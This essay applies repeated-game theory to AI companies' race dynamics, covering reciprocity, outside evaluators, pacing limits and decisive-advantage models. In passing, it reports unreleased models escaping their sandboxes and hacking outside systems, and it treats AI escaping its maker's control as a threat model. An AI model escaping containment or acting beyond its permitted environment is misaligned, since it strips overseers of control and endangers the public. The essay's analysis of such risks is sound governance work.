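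The clearest example of reciprocity in 2026 was an exchange of data. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a rarely disclosed measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's figures and said he was responding in kind (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Each company gave up something modest and neither had to slow down, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either would do if cooperation required a larger sacrifice.

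Rivals only partly matched Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards in September. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all agreed to outside checks in the accord. But an auditor who tests a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there with an employee's access. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

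OpenAI's rivals don't seem to have matched its biggest sacrifice, pausing training. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin cites a statement from OpenAI that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, also after an escape, so there may have been two pauses or one with uncertain dates. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost" and argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind. This argument makes most sense if its rivals didn't pause.

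In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman had already raised at a staff meeting the possibility of a joint pause with rivals, and adds that agreement could be difficult. A player using tit for tat would stop pausing after one round in which its rival didn't pause. OpenAI instead proposed common limits, which is closer to trying to change the game itself.

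### Recognising what rivals have done

In the tournaments, each program knew exactly what its opponent had just done. AI companies can't reciprocate reliably without similar knowledge of each other's actions, so Askell and colleagues recommend more openness. They point out that some parties have refused strict rules on autonomous weapons because nobody could monitor compliance.

Companies may also learn of a rival's possible defection very late. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rival playing tit for tat would not have known at the time that there was anything to retaliate against.

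Outside evaluators are the most direct remedy, but competition limits what they can disclose. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

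METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on removed material. A rival can then learn what a trusted evaluator concluded without seeing why. This may be the best available compromise, because the details that would prove a company's restraint could also help its rivals catch up. However, rivals then have to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

Companies can also publish standard measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor these measurements.

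OpenAI prefers perplexity, a common way of expressing pretraining loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit in pretraining, put its effort into reinforcement learning, and produce a more capable model while technically keeping its promise.

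By early December, outsiders had verified little of what the companies had offered. Anthropic's evaluators had started work and METR had reported, but the companies had supplied the loss curves themselves, the accord depended on promises, and the common limits were still a proposal.

### Punishing one company among many

Every game in Axelrod's tournaments had two players, so retaliation hit only the program that had defected. With several AI companies, retaliation can also harm those that cooperated. Suppose one company skips safety tests and another responds by skipping its own. The others now have two careless competitors, and the public faces two risky models. If the remaining companies respond in the same way, one defection can end cooperation among all of them.

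The threat is also hard to believe. A company that takes the dangers of AI seriously will be reluctant to add to them to punish a rival, and the rival knows this. Penalties that fall only on the defector make more sense. Askell and colleagues suggest public criticism, economic incentives, legal penalties and, for companies that behave well, early access to new computing power. Nvidia, a chip supplier that signed the accord, could offer that early access, but the four layers of controls apply to companies that train and deploy models.

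Companies also have to tell carelessness from bad luck. Askell and colleagues note that a company may defect unintentionally, by underinvesting in safety because it failed to foresee the consequences. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. If each had treated the others' incidents as defections, they could have fallen into long exchanges of retaliation, as tit for tat players do when there is noise.

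Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's incident had been its own, and responded by offering more openness. This kind of generosity works well when mistakes are common, but it becomes a weakness if companies learn that they can call any lapse an accident. That risk is another reason to want outside investigators.

### Cooperation or collusion?

Cooperation can harm outsiders, as in Axelrod's example of firms that keep their prices high. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from cooperating like this. An agreement among the largest AI companies to slow down could deprive customers of better products and protect the companies' own positions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post that proposed the limits, Altman and Brockman also write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

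Askell and colleagues reply that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. They compare careless AI development to pollution, where competition leaves the public worse off because firms don't bear the full cost of the damage. They also say that joint research must comply with antitrust law and support competition.

This is a good defence of shared safety tests but a weaker defence of pacing, because companies that agree to limit capabilities are agreeing to hold back what their customers pay for. Amodei stresses that pacing would not halt training or technical progress. He also concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In Pachocki's version, each company adopts the common limits individually. That might look less like a cartel, but companies that announce matching limits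 after discussing them in public could still attract a regulator's attention.

A government could remove much of the legal difficulty by setting the limits itself. Companies would then have less need for reciprocity, because the law would restrain them all. But no authority can set limits for both the United States and China, so any agreement between them on the pace of AI would still depend on the kind of cooperation Axelrod studied.

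## Would a decisive lead in AI turn the repeated game into a one-shot game?

The threat of retaliation deters a company only if the company will still have to deal with its rivals afterwards. A company that got far enough ahead could ignore them, so its decision to defect would be like a move in a one-shot game. This is the most serious objection to applying Axelrod's results to AI.

### The last round

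In theory, a known last round is enough to undo cooperation. Suppose two players know they will play exactly 200 rounds. Neither can be punished later for defecting in round 200, so both defect. Since that will happen whatever they do in round 199, they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to round 198, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

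Nobody knows when the AI race will end, if it ever does. An unknown end date only lowers w, and cooperation can survive that if w stays high enough. Cooperation is harder to sustain when a player can win and end the game by defecting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the idea to companies as well as states. Rivals could no longer punish whoever held such a lead. A company with a smaller lead could also escape retaliation from its rivals if they could never catch up, but governments could still act against it.

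In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will give states that have it a decisive economic and military advantage. He expects any arms control treaty to be unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. A country that abandoned the treaty could use AI to speed up AI research, and a rival only months behind might never catch up. Even a country that wanted the treaty to last might break it for fear that the other would do so first.

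### How large a prize cooperation can withstand

Suppose two players with the tournament payoffs both use grim trigger, and w is 0.9. Cooperating forever is then worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14, of which 9 come from the rounds of punishment. Now suppose that defecting also has a probability h of winning the game immediately, for a prize worth V. A defector who wins gets V instead of the 9 points, so defecting is worth 14 + h(V − 9). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if h(V − 9) is at most 16.

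| Chance that defecting wins outright | Largest prize at which cooperation survives |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 169 |
| 50 percent | 41 |
| 100 percent | 25 |

If the winner scored 5 points in every later round, the prize would be worth 45 points, and cooperation would fail once the chance of winning exceeded 44 percent. Greater patience raises this threshold only slightly, to 50 percent as w approaches 1, because a patient player also values a permanent prize more. Axelrod's advice to make the future matter more is therefore much less useful when defecting could secure a permanent lead.

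As these numbers illustrate, a prize does not automatically destroy cooperation, and the chance of winning it matters as much as its size. The numbers are not estimates for AI.

### Races with a finish line

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added a finish line to the repeated game. Players develop AI over a set number of rounds. Skipping safety work saves money and makes a player faster (50% faster in the main examples), but it risks a disaster that wipes out the player's own gains. The players share a small benefit each round, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they play tit for tat. Over time, players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

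In a typical example, the players share 4 points a round and the prize is 10,000 points. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 points a round, far more than the 4 points the players share. A conditionally safe player falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round. It then matches the rival's speed but never catches up, so the rival takes the whole prize. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth a hundredth of a point a round, and refusing to be exploited after the first round works much as it did in Axelrod's tournaments.

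An earlier paper on the same model, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), gives results for a 75 percent risk of disaster. The simulated population spent 81 percent of its time in a state where everyone always acted unsafely in the 100-round race, compared with 13 and 20 percent in two examples of the million-round race.

In the short race, reciprocity made no difference, but a high enough risk of disaster made players choose safety. When unsafe players went one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the group did better by being unsafe only if the risk of disaster was below a third. But safe strategies took over only when the risk was above 78 percent. Between those figures, players drifted towards being unsafe even though everyone would have been better off being safe. This range grew with more than two competitors, because a single reckless player could win the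 race.

The players in Han and colleagues' model copy successful players rather than plan ahead, so the model is a better guide to which habits spread than to what a well-informed company would decide. It still suggests that beliefs about timing matter. The earlier paper warns that announcing that human-level AI is about to arrive could speed up the race and make developers less careful.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, do model planning. In their one-shot game, two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated pace, and one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops it first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose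 c because of the added danger. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a probability x, below one half, of being first.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is 30, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice.

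In the repeated version, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each round, which ends the game. Until then, the countries earn interim returns from their progress. Suppose c is 10 and the interim returns are Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under grim trigger, the two choices are worth:

| Chance of AGI each round | Staying careful | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 87 | 65 |
| 50 percent | 63 | 65 |

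Staying careful is the better choice when AGI is probably some way off, but not when it may arrive in the next round. This agrees with Han and colleagues' result, although their model works quite differently.

Abraham and colleagues' assumptions make cooperation easier in some ways than it would be if the winner gained a decisive advantage. In their model, the country that comes second still receives something, and accelerating changes which country gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives. They also assume that both countries agree about the risks. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about the rivalry between the United States and China. In Root's analysis, repetition, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first each made the rivalry less stable, though shared risks that build up over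 time could make cooperation possible.

### Capability that accumulates

In Axelrod's tournaments, a defection lowered the other player's score but not its ability to retaliate. In a technology race, a defection may also take away the other side's ability to retaliate. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), argues that standard repeated games don't capture this because they leave out the weapons or knowledge that competitors carry over from one round to the next.

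In their own model, a country that falls too far behind can no longer threaten to rejoin the race. The leader can't solve this by promising regular payments to a rival that stays out, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. The rival foresees this and refuses. Sharing some research works better, since it keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal. When the rewards for being first are high, such a bargain is possible only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

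Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that give up nuclear weapons. AI companies have a strong commercial reason not to do anything similar, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest.

Cooperation can survive in a model where capability accumulates. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the companies cannot sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and grim trigger can sustain pacing. When the risk is high enough, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down temporarily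 even if its rival did not.

Slow detection makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. A company that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races too. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if companies detect racing quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could speed up detection by revealing progress on unreleased AI systems. But in their model, a lead only raises profits and never eliminates the rival, so the results do not cover a decisive advantage.

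### When winning could be a disaster

An AI powerful enough to dominate the world might also escape its maker's control, in which case the maker would lose along with everyone else. If such an escape is likely enough, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects.

Let W be the value of winning safely, D the (negative) value of disaster, and q the chance that the first superintelligence causes a disaster. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − q|D|. Holding back is better when q is above W/(W + |D|), because that payoff is then negative. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent.

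But if the other side is building it anyway, holding back does nothing to prevent a disaster and gives up the chance of winning. We can calculate how much trust is needed by assuming that losing is as bad as winning is good, that disaster is nine times as bad as losing, and that two builders are equally likely to win. If q is 12 percent, a side should hold back only if it is at least 81 percent sure that the other will. If q is 20 percent, it needs to be only 44 percent sure. When q is just above the threshold, mutual restraint is stable in principle, but a little doubt can destroy it.

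The calculation also assumes that:

- the first superintelligence settles the outcome for everyone
- both sides agree about q
- the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do
- stopping costs nothing compared with the present.

The second assumption is probably the weakest for AI companies. If one company puts the risk at 2 percent and another puts it at 20 percent, the first may think they are in a prisoner's dilemma while the second thinks they are in a stag hunt.

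Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They add that any technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. People who believe AI could provide a decisive advantage therefore have a particular reason to worry about a disastrous loss of control.

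*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view. It models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything but a failure ruins everyone. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the term "suicide region" for the situation in which both sides know the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race even more. The article argues that because a disaster would hit a country no matter who caused it, the rational move is to ignore the risk.

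That follows only if somebody will build the technology anyway. Each side then faces the risk of disaster whether or not it builds, and its choice affects only who gets the prize. If both sides could hold back, the risk would count fully against building. The disagreement is largely about whether each side can be confident that the other will stop.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, shows how seeing a rival stop could provide that confidence. In its model, developing AI is dangerous but using existing AI is not, and a company that stops can't start again. Once the risk is high enough, a company whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too. Backward induction therefore favours restraint here, because each company can stop knowing that the other will see it and follow.

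The result depends on each company immediately seeing when the other stops and trusting the other to act rationally. If detection is too slow or trust is too low, both may keep going until disaster is certain. Somewhat faster detection can even make things worse at first, because each company may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

### Would a lead be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in capability and could overcome nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other countries could build their own systems and stay roughly level. The same argument applies to companies, except that nuclear deterrence doesn't protect them from being put out of business by a rival.

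Early leads in AI have not always lasted. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues recall in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) that research talent was concentrated at DeepMind in 2019, and that DeepMind then attracted more. OpenAI, Anthropic and others still became serious competitors. This is only modest evidence against a permanent lead, because people did nearly all the research then. A company whose AI can do much of its research may be able to turn a small lead into a large one. Rivals may also misjudge the gap if they see only the models a company has released.

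Even if one huge leap would be decisive, companies might be able to divide it into smaller steps. In the illustration above, a leap that gave a defector a 50 percent chance of the 45-point prize would end cooperation. If each step gave a defector only a 5 percent chance, defecting would be worth 15.8 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. With timely checks, OpenAI's proposed limits would keep any company from getting more than one step ahead before the others responded, so the others could again punish a defector in later rounds.

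Limits on AI development work only if checking is quicker than development. If AI systems could produce much better successors within weeks, a company might take several steps before an inspector noticed the first. Slowing that process may therefore matter more than where any single limit is set.

### Simulated races

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give some idea of how people behave when they believe a decisive lead is close. They drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams usually played the United States, China and two technology companies, choosing policies and research projects each turn. In at least 39 of the sessions, some participants worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

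Teams agreed to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI in only a few sessions, and usually at least one team broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying such AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the organisers explicitly offered the choice in almost every session. In quite a few sessions, the second-place team attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, so fear of a decisive lead sometimes led to conflict before any team had one. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so the race did not always have a single winner.

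These are weak grounds for predicting what real companies would do. The organisers designed the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game also gave teams victory conditions and a final turn, which encourages defection at the end just as a known last round does. Good outcomes were most likely when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification, though even then a dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.
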